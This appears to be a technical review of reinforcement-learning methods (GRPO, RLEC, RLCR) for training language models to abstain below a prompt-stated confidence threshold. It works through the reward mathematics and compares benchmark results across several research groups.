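A model that ignores the stated penalty receives, on average, exactly the reward of a model trained with a fixed penalty of λ = 3.6. The variation around that average is only noise to such a model, because the same mistake on the same problem loses no points on one occasion and 10 on another. The model can improve on the fixed threshold only if it first starts to reply differently at different penalties, since the reward can only reinforce differences that already occur. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the model settles on the average because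 neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones.

The model also had little to gain from learning the more complicated rule. Mohamadi and colleagues' published scores average 0.68 points per problem when a separate model, trained at the matching penalty, is used for each penalty, and 0.65 when the model trained at a penalty of 2 is used for all of them. A single model that ignored the penalty completely could therefore earn about 96% of the reward that the separate models earn.

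The gain is small because the model gets so many of these problems right. Most problems are either safe to answer at almost any penalty or not worth attempting at any penalty above zero. If q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that followed the penalty perfectly would average 0.21 points, while one that always used the 78% threshold would average 0.11. The same training on problems of more varied difficulty would reward the model much more for following the penalty in the prompt.

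### How GRPO removes the threshold

He and colleagues found a different fault, in the training algorithm. They showed that when a group contains only two different rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the threshold t from the update.

All replies in a group respond to the same prompt, so they share the same t. Suppose a share ρ of the replies earns the higher reward H and the rest earn the lower reward L. Then

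mean = ρH + (1 − ρ)L,

standard deviation = (H − L) · √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

A reply with the higher reward is above the mean by (1 − ρ)(H − L), and one with the lower reward is below it by ρ(H − L). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L in both cases, leaving

advantage of the better replies = √((1 − ρ)/ρ),

advantage of the worse replies = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Only ρ remains. The threshold affected the rewards solely through the size of the gap between them, and the gap is gone.

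The upper part of the table gives the advantages for a group of eight replies with six wrong answers and two abstentions. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the mean score is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the mean and standard deviation are both nine times as large. The lower part of the table gives the advantages for a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions.

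| Group of eight | Reply | Divided, t = 0.5 | Divided, t = 0.9 | Not divided, t = 0.5 | Not divided, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Abstention | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Correct | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Abstention | −0.30 | 0.42 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
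| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Wrong | −1.51 | −1.72 | −1.25 | −7.25 |

In the group without correct answers, GRPO makes the same update at both thresholds, although the penalty for a mistake is nine times as large at t = 0.9. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the update at t = 0.9 would also be nine times as large.

The model can still learn something about t from a group with all three outcomes. In the example, two thirds of the attempted answers are correct, which is above 0.5 but below 0.9. The abstention's advantage is therefore negative at t = 0.5 and positive at t = 0.9, with or without the division.

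Under this reward, a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0 at every t, so groups containing only correct answers and abstentions carry no information about the threshold. The model has to learn the effect of t from groups that contain wrong answers, and the division spoils the most informative of these unless they also contain both a correct answer and an abstention.

The same cancellation may explain why Wu and colleagues' model abstained even at t = 0. At t = 0.01, a wrong answer loses only about 0.01 points, but in a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO still gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73. That advantage falls to zero only when t is exactly 0, which almost never happens when t is drawn at random between 0 and 1.

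Groups with correct answers have the opposite effect, but it is too weak. Che and colleagues showed for fixed penalties that once a model rarely answers, GRPO trains it towards a threshold of 50% whatever the penalty. That threshold is too low for a prompt with t = 0.9 and too high for one with t = 0.1. For example, a question with q = 0.3 is worth answering at t = 0.1, but GRPO would train the model to decline it.

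### Evidence for the diagnosis

He et al. repeated Explicit Risk Thresholding with Qwen3-4B-Base, using 15,000 problems from DAPO-Math and 15,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. Throughout training, the model abstained on validation questions from both sets at nearly the same rate whether the threshold t was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

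This rules out two simpler explanations. The run lasted about 590 steps, nearly ten times as many as Wu and colleagues', so the original failure wasn't just due to stopping too soon. In He and colleagues' setup, no threshold exceeded 0.9 and a tenth of the prompts had t = 0, which lowers the average penalty to about 1.4, so the failure doesn't require an infinite average penalty.

The most informative comparison is with a run that kept the same rewards and only left out the division by the standard deviation. In that run, the abstention rates at the three thresholds separated fairly early, though they fluctuated sharply.

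He and colleagues also report that the rates overlapped again when they added division by the standard deviation to their own corrected method. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the added division makes the method mathematically equivalent to Explicit Risk Thresholding. The corrected method multiplies all rewards at a given threshold by a common factor, which the division cancels. The experiment therefore amounts to a second run of the failed method, which is still useful because they trained each version only once.

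The diagnosis also requires groups with all three outcomes to be rare, and they were. They became rarer still during training, while groups with a single outcome came to dominate and most of the rest had two. (A group with a single outcome teaches the model nothing, with or without the division.)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, answers incorrectly 5% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. Only about one in ten groups of eight responses will contain all three outcomes. That share falls further as the model becomes more consistent on each question.

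He and colleagues also tried groups of 16 replies, which took roughly twice the compute to generate, and the model still didn't distinguish the thresholds. Larger groups should help because they are more likely to contain all three outcomes, which groups of 16 would do about 31% of the time in this example. On HotpotQA, however, the groups with all three outcomes soon disappeared. More of them remained on DAPO-Math, but the abstention rates still largely overlapped.

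He and colleagues attribute the DAPO-Math result to the many remaining groups with one or two outcomes. They may be right, but some doubt about the diagnosis remains, because if the lost threshold signal were the only obstacle, one would expect at least a modest separation where more of the signal survived.

### A model that failed without the division

Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle models with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. According to their appendix, the MATH runs used the same software and algorithm, again with eight replies per prompt. The single model whose abstention rate moved by only 8 points was therefore trained without the division that He and colleagues blame, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

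In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) originally designed Dr. GRPO to remove two biases from GRPO, not to train models on confidence thresholds. GRPO divides by the length of a reply, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. It also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which inflates the update on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the rewards on those questions vary little.

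*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact size of this second bias for a right-or-wrong reward and large groups. GRPO weights an improvement on a question by 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 at q = 0.5 and about 10 at q = 0.99, while Dr. GRPO weights all questions equally. GRPO therefore gives the least weight to questions of middling difficulty, where the right decision often depends on t. The formula doesn't cover a reward with three outcomes, but it suggests another way the division makes thresholds harder to learn. Mohamadi and colleagues had also removed this obstacle.

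Their model responded slightly, and in the right direction at every step, whereas the model in Explicit Risk Thresholding barely responded. Removing the division may explain the difference. But the two experiments also used different models, problems and prompts, and five penalties are presumably easier to learn than a continuous range of thresholds.

Removing the division also creates a problem, because the advantages in groups of wrong answers and abstentions now grow in proportion to λ. With Mohamadi and colleagues' five penalties and similar groups at each, the prompts with λ = 10 would supply 10/18, or 56%, of the total push towards abstaining, and the prompts with λ = 1 less than 6%. The model uses the same parameters at every penalty, so training at λ = 10 also changes its replies at λ = 1. Training at high thresholds can then outweigh training at lower ones, a problem that He and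 colleagues warn about and call gradient dominance.

Training length may also have mattered. Mohamadi and colleagues report results up to step 150. In one of He and colleagues' runs without the division, which used smaller rewards at high thresholds, the abstention rates separated clearly only after about 400 steps.

Another run by He and colleagues shows that a model can ignore the threshold even when the threshold still affects the updates. They omitted the division and multiplied all rewards by 1 − t, so a correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong answer lost t. This keeps penalties below 1 without changing when answering is better than abstaining. The abstention rates were again nearly the same at all three thresholds.

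The paper describes this result as consistent with the absence of a reward gap that depends on the threshold. The gap between a correct answer and a wrong one is always 1, but the gap between an abstention and a wrong answer is t. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, an abstention's advantage would be 0.375 at t = 0.5 and 0.675 at t = 0.9. The update therefore still depended on the threshold, but it differed less than twofold between these two thresholds, instead of ninefold. Apparently a training signal that depends on the threshold must also be strong enough for the model to learn from it.

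### Too much abstention without the division

Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't reliably prevent excessive abstention either. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both GRPO and RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and omits this division. They first trained a small neural network to find its way through a maze. The network earned 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for reaching an easy-to-reach safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Within a few training steps, both algorithms produced a network that always went to the safe square.

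The outcome depended heavily on the reward for using the safe square. With RLOO, the network almost stopped using that square when the reward was 0.1, kept some ability to reach the goal at 0.2, and collapsed at every value tested from 0.3 upwards. Language models trained on mathematics with RLOO could also end up always abstaining.

Arora and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, much the same mechanism that Che and colleagues described for fixed penalties. Vanishing gradients could also explain the needless abstention at t = 0 in Explicit Risk Thresholding, although that model always answered some questions. Both explanations could be true, since GRPO could push a model towards abstaining at low thresholds and weak gradients could then keep it there.

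Arora and colleagues changed the training objective to keep the gradient from vanishing, and trained one model at five levels of caution, each stated in words. The least cautious instruction was to attempt an answer even if unsure, and the most cautious was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Abstaining earned 0 under the first and 0.8 under the second, which implies thresholds of 0% and 80%. On AIME problems, wrong answers made up 79.1% of the total after training on a right-or-wrong reward. The most cautious setting reduced this to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

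This is evidence against the idea that a small model can't hold several levels of caution at once. It is weaker evidence that the model follows a threshold. The model had to learn five fixed phrases and had no numbers to interpret, and by these figures at most two thirds of its answers at the most cautious setting were correct, well short of 80%.

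## A training method that makes one model follow the threshold

Following any number the user writes is a much larger task than learning five fixed phrases. He and colleagues published a method for the larger task, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), on 26 October 2026. RLEC keeps the basic plan of Explicit Risk Thresholding but drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it must handle the very large penalties that the division had scaled down.

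### The training procedure

The starting models were Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. The training data were the same mix of DAPO-Math and altered HotpotQA questions that He and colleagues used to repeat Explicit Risk Thresholding. Each HotpotQA question comes with eight paragraphs, sometimes without one or both of the two that contain the answer. A careful reader can often see that something is missing, so these questions give the model a visible reason to abstain. Training then runs as follows:

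1. For each prompt, a program draws t. One time in ten it sets t to 0, and otherwise it picks a value evenly between 0 and 0.9, rounded to two decimal places.
2. The program puts t into a fixed instruction. The model should work through the problem step by step, "honestly assess how confident you are", and give a final answer only if it is at least t confident. Otherwise it should write "I am not sure."
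3. The model writes eight replies of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).
4. The program marks each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention and assigns the reward for that outcome at that t.
5. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and uses the difference as the advantage, without dividing by anything.
6. After 256 prompts the algorithm updates the model and starts on the next batch.

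Five passes through the data take about 590 steps and 1.2 million replies.

The instruction includes the threshold but not the points, whereas Wu and colleagues gave their model both. This difference in wording can't explain why RLEC worked and Explicit Risk Thresholding didn't, because He and colleagues also used the new instruction when they repeated the older method.

A tenth of the prompts set t to 0, so a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. On these prompts the model gets ordinary right-or-wrong training, in which it never gains by abstaining.

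### Shrinking the rewards without moving the threshold

Without the division, the size of the penalty feeds straight into the update. A mistake loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and about 0.11 points at t = 0.1, which is 81 times less. He and colleagues narrow this range by multiplying all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number the developer chooses. The rewards become:

- (1 − t)^b for a correct answer,
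- 0 for an abstention,
- −t(1 − t)^(b−1) for a wrong answer.

A model whose chance of being right is q then earns, on average, by answering

q(1 − t)^b − (1 − q) · t(1 − t)^(b−1) = (1 − t)^(b−1) · (q − t).

The first factor is positive for every t below 1, so the sign depends only on q − t, and answering is still worthwhile exactly when q is above t. All eight replies in a group share the same t, so b scales all their advantages equally and can't change which replies the training reinforces. It changes only the weight of high-threshold prompts relative to low-threshold ones.

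| b | t | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0 | −2.85 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 |

The rewards at b = 0 are the ones in the original instruction. At b = 1 they match the marking scheme in Kalai and colleagues' journal article, except that t points are subtracted from every outcome, which does not affect training.

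When b = 0, answering a question with q = 0.6 is worth 0.2 points at t = 0.5 and −3.0 points at t = 0.9. When b = 1, the values are 0.1 and −0.3. Both versions favor answering at t = 0.5 and abstaining at t = 0.9, but the gap between the two values is only an eighth as large when b = 1.

### Why b = 1 is too weak

The earlier run, whose abstention rates hardly differed between thresholds, used b = 1. He and colleagues link the small difference to the constant gap in the last column of the table. In a group with four correct answers, four wrong ones and no abstentions, the advantages at b = 1 are 0.5 and −0.5 at any threshold. At b = 0 they are 1 and −1 when t is 0.5, and 5 and −5 when t is 0.9. An untrained model presumably seldom says "I am not sure", so most of its groups would contain no abstentions, and at b = 1 the threshold has no effect on the updates from those groups.

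*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which a separate group released 19 days before RLEC, identifies the same problem and gives another example of it. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with the b = 1 rewards, again without dividing by the standard deviation, and with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompts. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points for a control model trained on the same prompts but with rewards fixed at the values for t = 0.75, so tying the reward to the threshold had added no control over coverage. The experiment was much smaller than RLEC's, with 504 questions and about 12,000 replies per run, and a longer run might have done better.

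The constant gap can't be the full explanation, because updates from groups that include an abstention still depend on the threshold. Setting b = 1 may also give the model less reason to abstain. Until the model learns to use t, it can only respond to the reward averaged over all thresholds. With RLEC's mix of thresholds, that average favors answering when q is above about 58% if b = 0, but above about 40% if b = 1. With b = 1, the model therefore abstains on fewer questions, so fewer of its groups include the abstentions it needs to learn what t means.

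### Why b = 0 is too strong

The original rewards (b = 0) made the abstention rates separate early but fluctuate sharply, probably because a small share of the prompts had a large influence on training. Only a tenth of prompts have t between 0.8 and 0.9. If the model produced the same mix of wrong answers and abstentions at every threshold, those prompts would supply 42% of the push towards abstaining at b = 0, compared with 21% at b = 1. A few extra mistakes on them can then dominate a batch, and the next batch may contain hardly any such mistakes.

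A fixed value of 0.5 avoided the worst of this, but the thresholds didn't separate clearly until about step 400 of 590.

He and colleagues therefore raise b steadily during training:

b = (current step)/(total steps).

At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points at the start of training, 2.85 halfway through and 0.9 at the end. At t = 0.5 the loss falls from 1 to 0.5, and at t = 0 the rewards never change. High-threshold prompts have the most influence while the model is learning that the threshold matters. Later, more of the training goes into answering correctly.

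The model keeps the distinction as b approaches 1, even though training with b = 1 fails to teach it. By then the model abstains often, and more often at high thresholds, so many of its groups contain abstentions. In those groups, the rewards still depend on t. On the HotpotQA validation questions, the abstention rate at t = 0.9 separated from the rates at lower thresholds around the middle of training and stayed separate until the end.

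### Results from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9

He and colleagues tested the trained models on three benchmarks of mathematics, three of factual knowledge and two of science. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%.

Models trained with ordinary RLVR, with Explicit Risk Thresholding and with TruthRL's fixed penalty hardly changed over the same range. The TruthRL model was trained on the same instruction as the RLEC model, but with a fixed penalty. Training on the instruction therefore isn't enough to make a model follow the number in it.

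An accuracy of 81% at t = 0.9 is 9 points below what the user asked for. The lower thresholds weren't much of a test, because a model that is right on 68% of its answers at t = 0.1 already satisfies every threshold up to 0.6 without being any more cautious. Average overconfidence (AOC) is the shortfall averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, so the 4B model's AOC of 0.013 with all questions pooled means a total shortfall of 13 percentage points. If the 81% also pools all the questions, about 9 of those 13 points come from t = 0.9 alone.

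The next table compares RLEC with ordinary RLVR. The score is the average number of points per question over the ten thresholds. At threshold t, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0. The benchmark average weights all eight sets equally, while the pooled figures give more weight to the larger sets.

| Model | Training | Forced accuracy, pooled | Forced accuracy, benchmark average | AOC, pooled | Score, pooled |
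|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary RLVR | 58.2% | 47.1% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 46.6% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B | Ordinary RLVR | 64.0% | 52.3% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 52.4% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLEC reduced forced accuracy by less than a percentage point at 4B and not at all at 30B, so the models became more cautious with little or no loss in their ability to solve problems. The larger model also comes much closer to the stated threshold. Its AOC of 0.001 means that the shortfall at t = 0.9 is at most about 1.5 points.

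Pooling hides a good deal of variation between subjects, however. When each benchmark gets equal weight, the 30B model's AOC is 0.083 and the 4B model's is 0.114, mainly because of the hardest factual questions. A small part of the 4B figure is an artefact of the measure, which counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. The 4B model's AOC on the AIME competition problems is exactly 0.090, which is what it would get by meeting every threshold up to 0.8 and abstaining on every problem at 0.9. It gets only 20% of those problems right when forced to answer, so abstaining on all of them would be sensible.

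He and colleagues also tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 1,024 replies to each problem at each threshold. Abstention rose steadily with the threshold, apart from small reversals between neighbouring values that they attribute to sampling noise, and accuracy generally met or exceeded t. The model evidently responds differently to 0.62 and 0.67, a finer distinction than any of the earlier single models showed.

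These are all rates over many questions, so the abstention rate can rise with the threshold even if the model makes some contradictory decisions, such as declining a question at t = 0.5 and answering it at t = 0.9. Moon found many such contradictions in models without special training. The RLEC paper doesn't report how often they occur with RLEC, and it states that its analysis doesn't assume a single underlying confidence for each question.

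### How much the schedule matters

Six versions of the 4B model use the same data and omit the division. They differ only in how b or the learning rate changes during training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. Each figure pools all the questions, except where the table gives the benchmark average.

| Version | Do abstention rates separate by threshold? | Forced accuracy | Forced accuracy, benchmark average | AOC | Score |
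|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b rises steadily from 0 to 1 (RLEC) | Yes, from mid-training | 57.4% | 46.6% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| b rises along a sine curve | Yes | 56.6% | 46.2% | 0.022 | 0.204 |
| b = 0 | Yes, early but unsteadily | 57.0% | 45.7% | 0.010 | 0.222 |
| b = 0.5 | Yes, but late | 57.2% | 45.8% | 0.008 | 0.222 |
| b = 1 | No | 58.3% | 46.6% | 0.029 | 0.198 |
| Falling learning rate | Yes | 56.7% | 45.3% | 0.011 | 0.219 |

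The schedule does slightly worse than both b = 0 and b = 0.5 on AOC and score, which measure the behaviour the method is meant to produce. He and colleagues chose it because they put answering ability first, and it has the highest forced accuracy of the five versions that distinguish between thresholds. They exclude b = 1 from that comparison, although its forced accuracy is higher. The schedule's forced accuracy exceeds that of b = 0.5 by 0.2 points with all questions pooled and by 0.8 points in the benchmark average. More than half of the 0.8-point difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

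The falling learning rate was a sensible control because it shrinks all updates as training goes on, whereas the schedule shrinks mainly the high-threshold ones. It gave the lowest average forced accuracy across the benchmarks, which fits the idea that the balance between thresholds matters and not just the size of the updates. But it scored better than the schedule on AOC and points.

The b = 1 model doesn't distinguish between thresholds, yet it scored 0.198 points per question, 93% of RLEC's score. Its AOC, averaged across the benchmarks, is slightly better than RLEC's, at 0.109 against 0.114. A model can do well on both measures by learning one reasonable level of caution and using it at every threshold, much like the fixed-penalty models. The evidence that RLEC follows the threshold is the spread of its abstention rates, which is barely visible in the summary scores.

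Dropping the division does not seem to harm ordinary training. With a right-or-wrong reward, the 4B model reached a forced accuracy of 58.2% without the division and 58.5% with it.

The run with b fixed at 0 also shows that a model can learn thresholds without the schedule. Mohamadi and colleagues' single MATH model barely responded to the stated penalty, although it used the same reward formula and also trained without the division. He and colleagues trained for longer and stated the threshold directly, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs may have helped too, since they are easy to recognise as not worth answering at most thresholds. But the model can't have learned only from those questions, because its abstention rates also differed between thresholds on the maths validation problems,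 where nothing is missing. All the RLEC runs used the same prompt and mix of questions, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

### More room to reason

On competition mathematics, a model limited to 4,096 tokens may run out before it reaches an answer. He and colleagues therefore trained and tested another 30B model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and kept the other settings the same.

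Its forced accuracy on AIME rose from 27% to 39%. On the other seven benchmarks, the gains and losses cancelled out. For example, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on GPQA science questions and fell by 3.6 on MATH-500. Overall AOC and score barely changed.

On the DAPO-Math validation problems, the model with the longer reasoning limit abstained less at high thresholds, particularly at t = 0.9, but it still abstained more at higher thresholds than at lower ones. This follows the answering rule, because longer reasoning raises q on some problems, and the model should answer the few that then cross the threshold. A model that had only learned to decline a fixed share of problems at t = 0.9 would not have changed. The longer limit applied in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show that a finished model would adjust if a user gave it more time.

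### One group's evidence

He and colleagues say RLEC is, to their knowledge, the first method to successfully train a single language model to follow explicit confidence targets. That seems right if the target must be a number in the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* had already put a number in the prompt, but its models hardly responded to it. Arora and colleagues got one model to adopt different levels of caution, but they stated the levels in words. The diagnosis is less new than the method, because Che and colleagues had shown in August that dividing by the standard deviation can erase the intended penalty when a model rarely answers.

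No other group appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism of RLEC. All the results come from one team, one family of models and one wording of the instruction. ByteDance Seed, the company laboratory where three of the five researchers work or were interns, also took part in the original work on Explicit Risk Thresholding, so even the repeat of that failure isn't fully independent. The RLEC paper lists a code repository, which should make it easier for others to check the results.

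They also trained each version only once, citing limited computing resources. They averaged over 16 replies per problem on AIME and two per question elsewhere, which reduces the noise in testing a given model but not the variation between training runs. Results varied between runs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, whose researchers trained each version three times from different random starting points and scored them on the same scale as RLEC. The version with threshold-dependent rewards beat the control by 0.051 and 0.075 points per question in two of the runs and lost by 0.019 in the third. Those runs were short and probably noisier than RLEC's, but the pooled scores of RLEC's six versions all lie within 0.024 points of each other, so retraining could easily change their order.

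The main result is better supported, and luck in a single run is unlikely to explain it. The 30-point rise in abstention is large and appeared at both model sizes, and every version with b below 1 for at least part of training separated the thresholds to some degree.

Other researchers apply the threshold outside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, describe each abstention-trained model as tied to a single answer rate, and found that TruthRL's coverage barely moved even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. RLEC, which wasn't among the three abstention methods they tested, is a counterexample to the general claim. They instead train the model only to answer correctly and use a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*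 (November 2026) also leaves the cutoff outside the model, and trains the confidence score to rank answers well at many levels of acceptable risk.

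## Training a confidence score and applying the threshold from outside

In external thresholding, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Software outside the model then shows the answer if c is at least the threshold t and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know". The model's input doesn't include t, so the model only has to estimate its chance of being right. The confidence can be a number the model writes out, the output of a second network, or a measure of how well several sampled answers agree.

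The software applies the threshold exactly, so it never shows a reply at t = 0.9 that it withheld at t = 0.5, a contradiction that was common in Moon's experiments. Any remaining errors come from c, which was often far too high in the untrained models that Wang and colleagues tested with this rule. Training therefore aims to make c match q, the true chance of being right.

### Averaging over every threshold

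A suitable reward follows from the scoring rule in the instruction. Take the version in which a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that any answer scores y − t. The rule shows the answer at every threshold up to c and withholds it at every threshold above c. The average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is therefore

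∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2.

Double this, and use the fact that y² = y when y is 0 or 1:

2cy − c² = y − (c − y)².

The right-hand side is the reward in RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Its first term rewards a correct answer, and its second subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. He and colleagues give this derivation in the RLEC paper. Wu and colleagues had already reached the same reward by averaging over thresholds, so RLCR in effect scores each reply at every threshold.

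To see why the reward favours truthful confidence, replace y by its average, q:

2cq − c² = q² − (c − q)².

This is largest when c = q. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 matters only at thresholds between those two values, where the rule now shows the answer. Showing it helps if q is above those thresholds and hurts if q is below them. The table gives the rewards for a question with q = 0.6.

| Reported confidence c | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward at q = 0.6 |
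|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A truthful report earns q² on average, so the model also gains by answering more questions correctly. The Brier term alone would not encourage this, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, a strategy that earns nothing under the full reward.

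This kind of training avoids several problems with training on the instruction itself. The model can't collapse into abstention because abstaining isn't an option, which is why Che and colleagues recommended the approach. The rewards always stay between −1 and 1. The model also learns more from groups without abstentions. With the points in the derivation, which RLEC uses at b = 1, the model learns nothing about t from a group containing only answers. With RLCR, a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at a confidence of 0.9 and only 0.09 at 0.3, so the model learns to lower its confidence even from a group made up entirely of wrong answers.

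### Three ways to train the score

For the average, Wu and colleagues tried both equal weights and weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which favour thresholds near 0 and 1. They cut the second version off a small distance from each end because the weights would otherwise grow without limit. If the cutoffs were at 0.01 and 0.99, about 26% of the weight would fall on thresholds above 0.9, compared with 9% for equal weights over the same range. This weighting gives a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than equal weights do. Reporting its true confidence is still the model's best choice under any weighting that gives every threshold some weight.

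Their third method doesn't require the model to write a number for its confidence. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL algorithm that uses a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward while the model writes. The critic learns by minimizing its squared error, so with a right-or-wrong reward, its best prediction at the end of a reply is the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers used that prediction as c.

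They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the maths problems they had used for Explicit Risk Thresholding. The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME competition. In the table below, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is a smoothed average gap between confidence and accuracy. The next column shows how much the ratio of right to wrong answers grows when the rule is applied across all thresholds, compared with answering everything. Points are per hundred questions, with 1 point lost for each mistake. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

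| Model | Forced accuracy | AUC | Calibration error | Ratio multiplied by | Points at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary right-or-wrong training | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 1.1 | −25.1 |
| 4B, written confidence, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 2.2 | 17.7 |
| 4B, written confidence, extremes favoured | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| 4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.3 | 18.4 |
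| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.738 | 0.164 | 1.7 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 1.2 | 39.8 |

All three methods turned a large loss at t = 0.5 into a gain without lowering forced accuracy. The equal-weight and critic versions also came close to passing both of Wu and colleagues' tests, which require accuracy above t on answered questions and below t on withheld ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a small model can surpass frontier models at judging its own uncertainty. Their AUC figures support this for BeyondAIME, but GPT-5 scores more than twice as many points at t = 0.5 because it can solve many more of the problems. The comparison is also between models trained to report their confidence on mathematics and models that were only prompted to report it. The ratio in the table also favors cautious models, because it doesn't count the correct answers that the rule withholds.

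The ranking of the three methods is less certain. On AIME 2024, the version with equal weights had the lowest calibration error, at 0.032 against 0.070 for the critic. On AIME 2025, the critic's was lower, at 0.042 against 0.077. Both sets are even smaller than BeyondAIME, so the differences may not mean much.

To be useful, a score must rank correct answers above wrong ones as well as have low calibration error. A model that gets 40% of questions right and reports 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated, but the rule can only show all its answers or none. RLSR, a method presented at the ICML 2026 conference, directly optimizes the trade-off between coverage and the error rate among answered questions. That trade-off depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Good ranking alone therefore doesn't ensure that a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of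 being right.

### RLEC against RLCR

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a threshold-conditioned model with external thresholding. They retrained RLCR on the same questions as RLEC and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as in RLEC. They showed an RLCR answer whenever its written confidence was at least t. The score is the average points per question over ten thresholds, as in the earlier RLEC results.

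| Model | Method | Forced accuracy, pooled | AOC, pooled | Score, pooled | Score, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 | 0.173 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

At 4B, RLCR has the better score and RLEC has the lower average overconfidence (AOC). RLCR's AOC probably doesn't reflect overconfidence, although He and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between compliance and usefulness. A model that answers nothing at t = 0.9 and meets every lower threshold gets an AOC of exactly 0.090, as RLEC may have done on the AIME problems. RLCR's AOC is also 0.090 with all questions pooled and on four of the eight benchmarks, so the 4B RLCR model probably reported a confidence of 0.9 or more very rarely, if at all.

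This caution has a drawback on GSM8K, the school maths set among the four benchmarks. The model gets 93% of the questions right when it must answer, yet a user who asked for 90% confidence would have received no answers. The missing answers barely lower the score, because a correct answer earns only 0.1 points at t = 0.9.

RLEC did better than RLCR on both measures at 30B, but the advantage came from factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC scored −0.132 and RLCR −0.311, although the two models had similar forced accuracy. RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the five maths and science benchmarks. On the two hardest factual sets, neither method scored better than always abstaining would.

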